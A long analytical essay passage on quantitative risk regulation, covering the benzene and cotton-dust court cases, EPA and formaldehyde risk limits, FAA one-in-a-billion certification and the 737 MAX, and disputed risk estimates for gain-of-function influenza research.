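Thurgood Marshall wrote for the four dissenters. He argued that Congress had told the secretary to ensure that "no employee" suffers material harm, and that Stevens had used a routine phrase from the definitions to override that instruction. Marshall also thought the test required evidence that OSHA could not get. Leukaemia can appear more than 20 years after exposure, and companies had only recently had to bring levels down near 10 ppm, so direct evidence about lower levels would not exist for many years. If the Court insisted on numbers, he argued, OSHA would either do nothing or "deceive the public" by acting on speculative assumptions. Workers would bear the consequences of the uncertainty in the meantime.

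Marshall's reading of the Act seems more natural, because courts don't usually let a general definition override a specific instruction. A later decision on cottonseed mills showed that his worry about uncertainty was also reasonable. According to the Justice Department, the medical experts agreed that the dust in these mills had some of the biological activity of the dust in cotton textile mills, and unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers. But in 1985 the secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits could substantially reduce.

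In the benzene case, the Court did not decide whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. It answered that question a year later in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, a case about cotton dust, which causes a lung disease that can severely disable textile workers. Writing for a five-to-three majority, Brennan (1981) held that OSHA need not weigh them. He reasoned that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except those that make protecting it unachievable.

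OSHA had much better evidence in this case. Its data showed the disease becoming more common in a nearly straight line as the dust increased. OSHA expected 25 percent of workers to have at least the mildest form at the limit the industry preferred for yarn manufacturing, and 13 percent at its own stricter limit. The unions wanted to halve the limit again, but OSHA rejected this as beyond the industry's technical ability.

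Together the two rulings give costs a smaller role than they have under Britain's gross disproportion test. In the United States, once OSHA has found a significant risk from a toxic substance, an industry can't avoid a limit by showing that its costs far exceed its benefits. It has to show that the limit is technically or economically infeasible. Companies therefore have a strong reason to contest the risk estimate, because a successful challenge to it can stop a rule altogether.

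### OSHA's second attempt

To restore the limit of 1 ppm, OSHA had to estimate the risk at 10 ppm. By 1986 significant risk was no longer the obstacle. The steelworkers' union brought *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* in the D.C. Circuit, and several industry groups joined the case. The judges described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed.

Better estimates of past exposure had made a calculation possible. *Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment* (1987) examined deaths in a group of exposed workers and estimated their exposure from old air samples, filling the gaps by interpolation. It expressed each worker's total exposure in ppm-years, the average concentration multiplied by the number of years. Forty years' work at the old limit of 10 ppm would add up to 400 ppm-years. The table compares the leukaemia deaths in each exposure group with the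 number expected in unexposed people.

| Total exposure (ppm-years) | Equivalent average over 40 years | Leukaemia deaths relative to expected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Under 1 ppm | 1.1 times |
| 40 to 199 | 1 to 5 ppm | 3.2 times |
| 200 to 399 | 5 to 10 ppm | 11.9 times |
| 400 or more | 10 ppm or more | 66.4 times |

These figures are strong evidence against the old limit, since the most exposed group had received at least as much benzene as a full career at 10 ppm would legally allow. They are much weaker evidence about 1 ppm, because a 10% increase in a rare disease could easily be due to chance. Even the group as a whole had few deaths, and its rate of 3.4 times the expected one had a statistical margin of 1.5 to 6.4. The exposure unit also rests on the assumption that 100 ppm for four years is equivalent to 10 ppm for 40 years. If short, heavy exposures do more damage than long,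 light ones, the table overstates the danger of working at the legal limit.

OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm of benzene, according to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in The Synergist, a magazine for workplace health specialists. If risk is proportional to dose, the prediction at 10 ppm is about 100 deaths per 1,000. Assessors who agree on that figure could still disagree about how risk changes with dose below 10 ppm. If risk rises with the square of the dose, the prediction at 1 ppm is 1 death per 1,000 instead of 10. If the body can handle 1 ppm without harm, the prediction is zero.

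The table gives some support to an upward curve. Between the middle two groups, exposure rises about two and a half times (taking the midpoint of each range), while the excess over the expected deaths rises nearly five times. But with so few deaths, this is weak evidence against a straight line. The risk estimates also depended on which workers were studied. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* applied the results of three studies to exposure at 10 ppm, and the highest estimate of leukaemia deaths was about three and a half times the lowest.

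None of these curves would have justified keeping the old limit, because they all start from the same high risk at 10 ppm, the level at which the Court had asked for a finding. The shape of the curve mattered more for whether OSHA should go below 1 ppm. The risk remaining at the new limit is ten times Stevens's example of one in a thousand if the curve is a straight line, and exactly one in a thousand if it is squared.

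The rule that followed, OSHA's *Benzene* (1987), set the limit at 1 ppm from December of that year and added a short-term limit of 5 ppm. NIOSH had supported 1 ppm but warned that a daily average would not protect workers enough without a limit on short exposures. A worker could breathe 32 ppm for 15 minutes and clean air for the rest of an eight-hour shift, and the average would still be 1 ppm.

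According to The Synergist, feasibility stopped OSHA from setting a lower limit. NIOSH recommends a limit of 0.1 ppm, which would reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000 under OSHA's linear model. But both of OSHA's 1987 limits remain in force, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Stevens was right that OSHA could quantify the risk, and its estimate supported the limit it had originally wanted. But the limit took effect nine years late. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost* estimates that during the delay about 9,600 workers breathed air containing 1 to 10 ppm of benzene, and another 370 breathed higher concentrations. Some of the delay led to better evidence, but it is hard to say how much, because the Ohio findings had already given OSHA good reason for concern in 1977.

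### The same chemical outdoors

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates the benzene that factories release into outdoor air. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that environmental groups had sued the agency for taking industry's costs into account. In 1987 a federal appeals court told EPA to decide in two steps. It must first determine what risk is acceptable by looking only at health. It must then set the standard with an "ample margin of safety", and at that point it may consider costs and technology.

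EPA proposed four ways of taking the first step. One was a case-by-case judgement, and the others were fixed limits: one cancer case a year in the exposed population, a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, or 1 in a million for that person. A limit on individual risk does not account for the number of people exposed. If 100 million people each ran a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, all of them would be well within the 1 in 10,000 limit, but about 14 a year would develop cancer. A limit on the number of cases, however, could allow a very high risk to a few people living beside a plant.

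EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) combined the approaches. In the first step, the agency presumes that a risk is acceptable if the most exposed person has no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer. This hypothetical person breathes the highest predicted concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years, so the estimate is deliberately high. EPA may still reject a lower risk if many people face it or the evidence of harm is especially strong. In the second step, the agency tries to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million.

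The appeals court had told EPA to ask which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live". EPA responded by surveying everyday risks, much as Chauncey Starr had done twenty years earlier, and listed lifetime risks of early death from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. The survey yielded no general rule, and EPA could say only that 1 in 10,000 was lower than many common risks and matched many of its own earlier decisions. The survey seems to have had little influence on the choice of that figure.

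The second step has more effect on what factories must do. For plants that make ethylbenzene and styrene, the highest individual risk was already 2 in 100,000, and EPA expected about one cancer case nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have cut emissions by less than 1 percent and cost $200,000 a year, or at least $6 billion per case prevented, and EPA required nothing more. For benzene storage tanks, the highest risk was between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000. The agency ordered controls on the tanks that lacked them, to bring the highest risk down to 3 in 100,000.

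Federal regulators thus allow very different risks from the same chemical. OSHA estimates that a worker exposed to benzene at the legal limit for a whole career has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying of leukaemia caused by it. EPA normally starts to object when the most exposed neighbour's chance of getting cancer passes 1 in 10,000. This roughly hundredfold difference is probably due to the agencies' different statutes. OSHA can tighten its limit only as far as industry can comply, while EPA must decide what risk is acceptable before it may consider costs. Workers' greater choice about the risk hardly explains so large a difference, since Britain's limits for workers and the public differ only tenfold.

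### The formaldehyde dispute

When EPA (1988) proposed the two-step framework, it said the framework would not apply to its other programmes. One of these, under the Toxic Substances Control Act, covers formaldehyde, which is used in the resins that bind plywood and particleboard and is also found in insulation and other building materials. Under this law, EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk". The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Seeks Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Calculation Memo* (2025) explains that EPA must make this decision without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule to control it.

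In December 2024, under the Biden administration, EPA completed its evaluation and found that formaldehyde presents an unreasonable risk. On 3 December 2025, under the Trump administration, it issued a draft that keeps the overall finding but proposes to change the calculation by revising the figures for short-term inhalation.

EPA's assessors calculate a margin of exposure by dividing the point of departure, a concentration linked to a health effect, by the concentration that people actually breathe. They compare this margin with an uncertainty factor, which allows for sensitive people and gaps in the data. The draft sets the point of departure at 0.3 ppm and the uncertainty factor at 1, according to CIRS Group's *U.S. EPA Releases Draft Update on Formaldehyde Risk Calculation, Seeks Public Comments*. A worker who breathes 0.1 ppm has a margin of 3, which passes. With an uncertainty factor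 of 10, the same exposure would fail, and the highest passing concentration would drop tenfold, from 0.3 ppm to 0.03 ppm.

The overall finding stands, but the American Industrial Hygiene Association's *EPA Proposes Threshold for Formaldehyde Risk* (2025) reports that EPA no longer expects some uses of formaldehyde to pose an unreasonable risk to workers. Companies with those uses would have a much stronger case for being left out of the eventual rule.

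EPA (2025) attributed the change to feedback from independent peer reviewers, but researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, linked it to industry in *EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (UCSF PRHE, 2025). They wrote that the draft sidelines the chronic effects of formaldehyde and radically narrows the scientific basis for regulating what people inhale. If EPA adopts it, they said, the agency will have put industry's interests ahead of health.

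Both accounts can be true, since companies may ask for a change that independent reviewers also recommend. The critics' point about chronic effects matters more than motive. A threshold based on short exposures protects people from long-term harm only if that harm doesn't occur at lower concentrations. OSHA and the oil companies argued about a similar question in 1978.

Public comments closed on 2 February 2026, and EPA said it would then decide whether the evaluation needed updating. Meanwhile it kept preparing a rule to control the risk. In September 2026 EPA's page on formaldehyde still listed the 2024 evaluation as final and the revision as a draft.

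## Airliner certification and the one-in-a-billion rule

In the United States, no airline may carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules, whereas in the benzene case the regulator had to show that a chemical was dangerous before it could tighten a limit. For systems such as the flight controls, the central rule is that any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". The FAA takes this to mean a probability of about 1 in a billion or less per hour of flight. No single failure may have such a result, however unlikely it is.

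Nobody can confirm a rate of 1 in a billion by testing. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to fly a billion hours. The manufacturer therefore has to calculate the probability, and the answer depends on what its engineers assume.

### Where the number comes from

The figure comes from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for manufacturers, describes how the British regulator derived it, starting in the 1960s. The regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft system design caused a tenth of them. It concluded that all of Concorde's systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

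The regulator found it impractical to check a design against that total, because engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results. It instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and allowed each one a hundredth of the 1 in 10 million total, or 1 in a billion. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

Each step uses a round number, and at least one is open to dispute. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine Vertical, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, so on this account the target of one per 10 million improved on past performance, whereas on the FAA's account it only matched it. The assumption of 100 failures matters just as much. If an aircraft had 500 and each only just met its limit, together they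 would cause an accident every 2 million hours.

The FAA says the figure is not a target for the accident rate, and that it has kept the figure because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe. That is a reasonable defence, although the good record is due to the whole method, including the ban on catastrophic single failures, not just the figure.

Like Chauncey Starr's estimates, the derivation starts from the risks people already run. At the British starting rate, somebody who flew 100 hours a year would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in a severe accident that year. This happens to equal the British limit on a member of the public's risk of death from a nuclear plant. The derivation leaves out the benefits of flying and the cost of making aircraft safer, so the number keeps whatever balance airlines and passengers had reached by the 1960s. Because it is a rate per hour,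 it allows twice as many accidents if people fly twice as much.

### How severity sets the permitted probability

Most failures would not destroy an aircraft, so the FAA allows them to happen more often than those that would. Engineers list what could go wrong with each function and classify each failure by its effects. The class determines the highest probability the FAA will normally allow.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
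|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Moving a failure up one class makes the limit 100 times stricter. Every failure in the top class has the same limit, whether it would kill two people or 500.

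To estimate the probability of a serious failure, engineers often draw a fault tree. They put the failure at the top and work downwards through everything that could cause it, until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. As in nuclear safety analysis, they multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together. Where either failure would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is a close approximation when both are small.

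The FAA gives an example for a flight of two and a half hours. In one branch of the fault tree, two parts must both fail to cause a disaster. The first fails about once in 10 million hours, so the chance that it fails during the flight is 1 in 4 million. The second fails four times in a million hours, and a failure would go unnoticed until the next check, which may be 1,000 hours away. The engineers therefore put the chance that it has already failed at 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two chances gives 1 in a billion for the flight. The tree contains seven such combinations, and their combined probability is about 2.2 in a billion for the flight, or 0.9 in a billion per hour.

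The design in the example therefore passes the one-in-a-billion test but breaks a rule that the FAA added in 2024. If two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe, and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Checking the second part every 250 hours would solve that problem, but the design would still have another, because the manufacturer must also eliminate serious hidden failures as far as practical, a duty that resembles Britain's ALARP.

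Some dangers can't be analyzed with a fault tree. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the guidance in force until August 2024, called it infeasible to estimate how many errors remain in a piece of software. The FAA controls those errors through rules on how companies write and check the code. It also could not work out how likely the various kinds of evacuation are, so for emergency exits it requires particular design features instead of a calculation.

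Even where engineers can calculate a risk, they have some choice over the inputs. The FAA lists probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification. For flight conditions that call for a stall warning (the alarm that tells pilots the wings are about to lose lift), it lists both 1 in 100 flights and 1 in 250,000 flights. A faulty stall warning would look 2,500 times less dangerous to an analyst who used the second figure instead of the first.

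The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. If engineers judge that pilots will recognise a failure and that responding will not overload them, the analysis may treat the response as certain to succeed. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots react correctly. The fault causes no accidents if they always do, but if one crew in 100 fails, it causes one accident in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit.

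### Who does the work

The manufacturer classifies the failures. Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, the manufacturer had to use "experienced engineering and operational judgment" to classify each failure and choose a method of assessing it. It then sought the agreement of the FAA's certification office.

The manufacturer's staff also do much of the checking. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private individuals and companies. Boeing has a unit that does this work under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. Its members are Boeing employees, but they act for the FAA when they decide whether part of the design complies with the rules. The FAA sets the threshold, chooses which decisions to keep for itself and supervises the unit.

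There are good practical reasons to let a manufacturer's employees act for the regulator. The people who know a new design best work for the manufacturer, and an agency that checked everything itself would have to duplicate every manufacturer's engineering department. But these employees depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. Congressional investigators identified "conflicted representation" as one of the five main factors in the 737 MAX accidents, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

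### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some extreme manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017.

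In its safety analysis, Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. It expected pilots to recognise the movement, counteract it within about four seconds and, if necessary, switch off the electric motor causing it.

That class determined which designs were acceptable. Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. That rate is acceptable for a major failure, and a design may depend on a single sensor. For a catastrophic failure, the rate is 10,000 times too high, and the ban on single failures rules the design out anyway. If the failure had been classed as catastrophic, Boeing would have needed a different design, such as software that compared both sensors and ignored them when they disagreed. If the sensors failed independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be 1 in 10 billion.

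Boeing had evidence against the assumption before the aircraft entered service. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulated MCAS failure in which a Boeing test pilot took about 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had marketed the MAX to airlines as needing little new training, and it removed references to MCAS from the material it gave to pilots. The safety analysis therefore relied on a quick reaction from pilots who did not know the system existed.

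The day before the first crash, a mechanic replaced a sensor on a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the new sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the crew which switches to use. They landed safely, but the captain did not record the use of the switches in the maintenance log. On 29 October 2018, the next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times while confusing alarms sounded, before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

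Three crews therefore faced the malfunction on these two aircraft, and only one recovered, with the help of an extra pilot. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are very hard to reconcile with the assumption that pilots always cope. Some commentators blamed the pilots' skill or the airlines' maintenance. The House committee noted that both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and that a false reading had triggered MCAS in both accidents. Poor maintenance may explain why the Lion Air sensor was wrong, but not why one wrong sensor could bring down an airliner.

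Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee, whose report was written by the Democratic majority's staff after an 18-month investigation, replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system must be broken. The claim of compliance is doubtful. The regulation bans single failures with catastrophic results, and the failure of a single sensor had such a result. The design complied only as long as everybody accepted Boeing's classification of that failure as less than catastrophic.

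### The decision to keep flying

After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told airlines how pilots should respond to the malfunction but did not name MCAS. It also estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged, reportedly at about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The House committee titled its account of this analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

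Rough numbers show why the decision could have looked defensible. Suppose that 5,000 aircraft each fly 80,000 hours over their lifetimes, for a total of 400 million hours. The one-in-a-billion rule would allow 0.4 accidents from one fault over that time, so 15 is nearly 40 times too many. No regulator could accept that rate permanently, but it is only one crash in about 27 million hours. In the winter of 2018 the fleet was still small, and 300 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take about 30 years to fly that many hours. On these figures, the chance of another crash in the 19 weeks after the first was little more than 1 percent, even without the warning to pilots.

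The second crash came at the end of those 19 weeks, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later. The agency's estimate was probably far too low, though extreme bad luck is also possible. The fleet had already lost an aircraft within 17 months of entering service, when it was even smaller. An estimate of how often the fault would kill people also has to include how often pilots would fail to control it, and the first crash had called that assumption into question.

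### The exemption request and the new rules

Boeing later asked for permission to rely on pilots again. The 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft, was still awaiting certification when Boeing found that its engine anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlets if left on too long in dry air. In the worst case, an inlet could break apart and pieces hit the fuselage. Larger versions with the same fault were already in service, and the FAA had told their pilots to switch the system off within five minutes of leaving icy conditions. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption to let the MAX 7 enter service on the same terms while the company designed a permanent repair.

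Supporters of the exemption argued that the fault had not caused an accident and that an instruction already covered it, while opponents argued that a busy crew can easily forget a switch. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel had nothing to do with the de-icing system, but the accident made it much harder for Boeing to ask for trust. Boeing withdrew the request later that month after pressure from members of Congress, which probably did more to settle the matter than any new estimate of the risk.

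By then Congress had changed the law. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf. It also restricted the FAA's power to delegate decisions about critical new design features until the agency itself has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers clearly document failures and pilots' response times, which the agency implemented through guidance in 2024. Under that guidance, engineers should consider what happens if the pilots do nothing or react late, and should consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour. Complicated cases may need a simulator test.

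Some of this advice was overdue. According to the FAA's 2024 regulation *System Safety Assessments*, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, recommended written guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions when a design uses new technology. The FAA certified the MAX three years later, and the guidance did not appear until 2024. The limits on hidden failures, which the regulation added, took even longer, since an advisory group had proposed consistent criteria for them in 2010.

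Manufacturers complained mainly about duplication in the new regulation. Almost every organisation that commented asked the FAA to follow the European rules more closely, because any difference could force a company to prove the safety of one design in two ways. The FAA largely agreed. Europe had adopted its version in January 2020, and both sides already used the one-in-a-billion figure.

The FAA still delegates some of its work to manufacturers. Its *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires more companies, including aircraft manufacturers, to run a formal system for finding and controlling hazards in their own work. In September 2025 the agency again let Boeing staff issue the final safety certificates for some newly built aircraft, a task it had taken over for the MAX after the crashes. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design, which is separate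 from judging whether the design is safe.

The new guidance would make it harder to hide an assumption like the one about MCAS, but it still leaves the crew's response outside the calculation. If engineers and the FAA agree that pilots will cope, the analysis may still rely on them. A stricter limit for catastrophic failures would not help. Even if it had been 1 in 10 billion, Boeing could still have classified the MCAS failure as major and met the limit of 1 in 100,000 for major failures with a single sensor.

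A stricter limit could make matters worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. In aviation, a manufacturer's easiest response to the limit on catastrophic failures may be to argue that a failure isn't catastrophic. The manufacturer can believe this and still be wrong, and pilots who haven't been told what is about to fail are best placed to test it.

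## Pathogen research, where the experts are the regulated party

Some virologists alter viruses in the laboratory to find out what would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. This work is usually called gain-of-function research, though the term also covers a lot of harmless genetics. The results might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature and prepare a vaccine early, but the altered virus might also infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic. A regulator who wants to know how likely an accident is, or how much the results are worth, has to ask virologists, and the ones who know the most are often those doing the experiments. The FAA also depends on the people it regulates, but it can hold them to a figure of 1 in a billion. The US government has never set such a figure for pathogen research.

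The dispute began in 2011 with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Fouchier called his "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended removing key details from both teams' papers so that nobody could repeat the experiments to do harm. The papers were published in 2012.

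The researchers themselves called the first halt. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this work for 60 days, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. They extended the pause and declared it over a year after announcing it. The regulated party had decided both when to stop and when it was safe to start again. About a month after the pause ended, the US government released new rules for research on H5N1 and some other pathogens, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

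In October 2014 the government went further and paused new funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air, so whether a project was covered depended on what a virologist would anticipate. It affected 18 of more than 250 federally funded projects on these viruses.

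### Two estimates from the same records

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, supported the pause. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they wanted a quantitative risk assessment before the experiments resumed and gave an example of how to do one.

One estimate of pandemic risk starts from accidents in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. US laboratories had reported four infections of staff at this level in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory each year. (Records from one federal institute gave about 1 percent per full-time worker.) In simple models, the chance that such an infection would spread out of control ranged from 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the laboratory rate by the chance of spread gives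 a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 that a laboratory working on a virulent, transmissible flu virus will start a pandemic in a given year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 1 to 60 percent of those infected would die. They estimated that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, and put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million looks like a slip, because their inputs give about 17 million deaths in a world of 7 billion people, a figure that also fits the lower expected toll of 2,000.

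Spread over 7 billion people, the expected deaths from a single laboratory give each person a yearly risk of dying of between 1 in 3.5 million and 1 in 5,000. Under the British limits for nuclear power, the lower risk would be broadly acceptable and the higher one intolerable. The risk looks worse as a societal risk, because all the deaths would come from one event. Ten laboratories at the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would together have about a 1 in 100 chance of starting a pandemic each year, ten times the highest chance of disaster that Britain's HSE thought society might tolerate.

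Fouchier replied the next month in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same national records but adjusted them for his own laboratory. He concluded that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on far less often than once every 33 billion years, a risk he called negligible.

The two estimates for one laboratory in one year differ by a factor of about 40 million when each uses its highest chance of spread. The table shows where the difference comes from.

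| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he counts fewer than one instead of four | 4 | Accident records |
| Ten people have access to his laboratory, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Accident records and his own staffing |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | Studies of the general population |
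| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Clinical studies |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Assumes at most one contact instead of about 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 | Ferret experiments |

The three largest adjustments, one of 10 and two of 100, together account for a factor of 100,000. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much the extra containment helped, but he regarded his figures as conservative.

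Some adjustment is clearly right, because a national average is a poor guide to a laboratory with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves listed better containment and vaccination as reasons why their estimate might be too high. But in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), they disputed nearly every step. Even if nobody catches a virus in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 percent, not much lower than the 0.2 percent they had used. They argued that Fouchier had counted part of the protection from vaccines and treatment twice, because many workers in the accident records already had vaccines or prompt treatment. They thought that drugs and vaccines together would probably cut an infected worker's infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8 instead of 100, and only if somebody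 noticed the infection in time.

Their most damaging objection was that accidents can happen outside the laboratory that made the virus. In three incidents that came to light in 2014, staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories, wrongly believing it was safe. Fouchier's cabinets, vaccines and quarantine would not protect people who received the virus through such a mistake. One error would bypass several safeguards at once, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities understates the risk, as it can at a nuclear plant.

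Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues that when a calculated probability is extremely small, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than the result. If there is a 1 percent chance that Fouchier's analysis is wrong and the real risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the overall risk is at least 1 in a million a year, some 30,000 times his estimate.

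Fouchier's figure isn't credible as a probability, although his laboratory is probably much safer than average. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range has better support, but they offered it as an illustration for others to challenge and correct. Neither side was neutral. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field with US and European funding, and concluded that restarting the research was "sensible and acceptable". Lipsitch had argued against these experiments before he published the estimate.

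### The commissioned assessment

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for an assessment directed by people with no personal stake in the outcome. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to make an independent assessment. It commissioned a separate ethical analysis, according to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016).

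Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the advisory board that the firm's eight-month study had quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified the risk of deliberate misuse, and separately assessed the benefits. The analysts compared altered viruses with natural ones to find how much risk the alterations added. They could not reliably estimate the absolute risk because too much information about laboratory accidents was missing. Two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for more basic research on biosafety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*.

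Others have drawn absolute figures from the report anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes it to imply that the chance of an accident in this kind of US research causing a global pandemic is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. The upper figure for all such US research matches Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure for a single laboratory, so Gryphon's analysts seem to have thought each laboratory safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby did. But even the lower figure is more than half a million times Fouchier's estimate, and the number of American laboratories can explain very little of that difference.

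The analysts still needed the regulated party's help. They interviewed 86 people, including many who worked on influenza viruses and coronaviruses (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016, *Additional Interview Data*). Outsiders had little time to check the resulting report. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to read its thousand pages before the advisory board met, and he commented only on the chapter about accidents.

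### What the research is worth

Supporters of the research hope it will show which natural viruses are close to causing a pandemic. Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics have occurred roughly every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. He may well be right, but this supports doing the research only if it makes natural pandemics rarer or less deadly.

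Suppose a natural pandemic kills 10 million people every 30 years, or about 330,000 a year on average. If one laboratory's research reduced that toll by 1 percent, it would save 3,300 lives a year, more than the 2,000 expected deaths at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. A 0.1 percent reduction would save only 330, so the research would do more harm than good even on their lowest estimate.

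Nobody knows the percentage. A finding saves lives only if it helps officials recognise a dangerous strain, they act on the warning, and their action works better than what they would have done without it. CDC scientists reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia because viruses there had features identified in the ferret experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody could tell whether this had improved any decision, because nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance.

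They also argued that the right comparison is with other uses of the same money, such as safer flu research or better vaccines. The research that would replace the dangerous experiments might also bring discoveries nobody can foresee, so this benefit, which supporters often cite for basic research, doesn't favour the experiments. The comparison seems logically right to me, but it makes the assessment harder because someone has to estimate the benefits of two research programmes.

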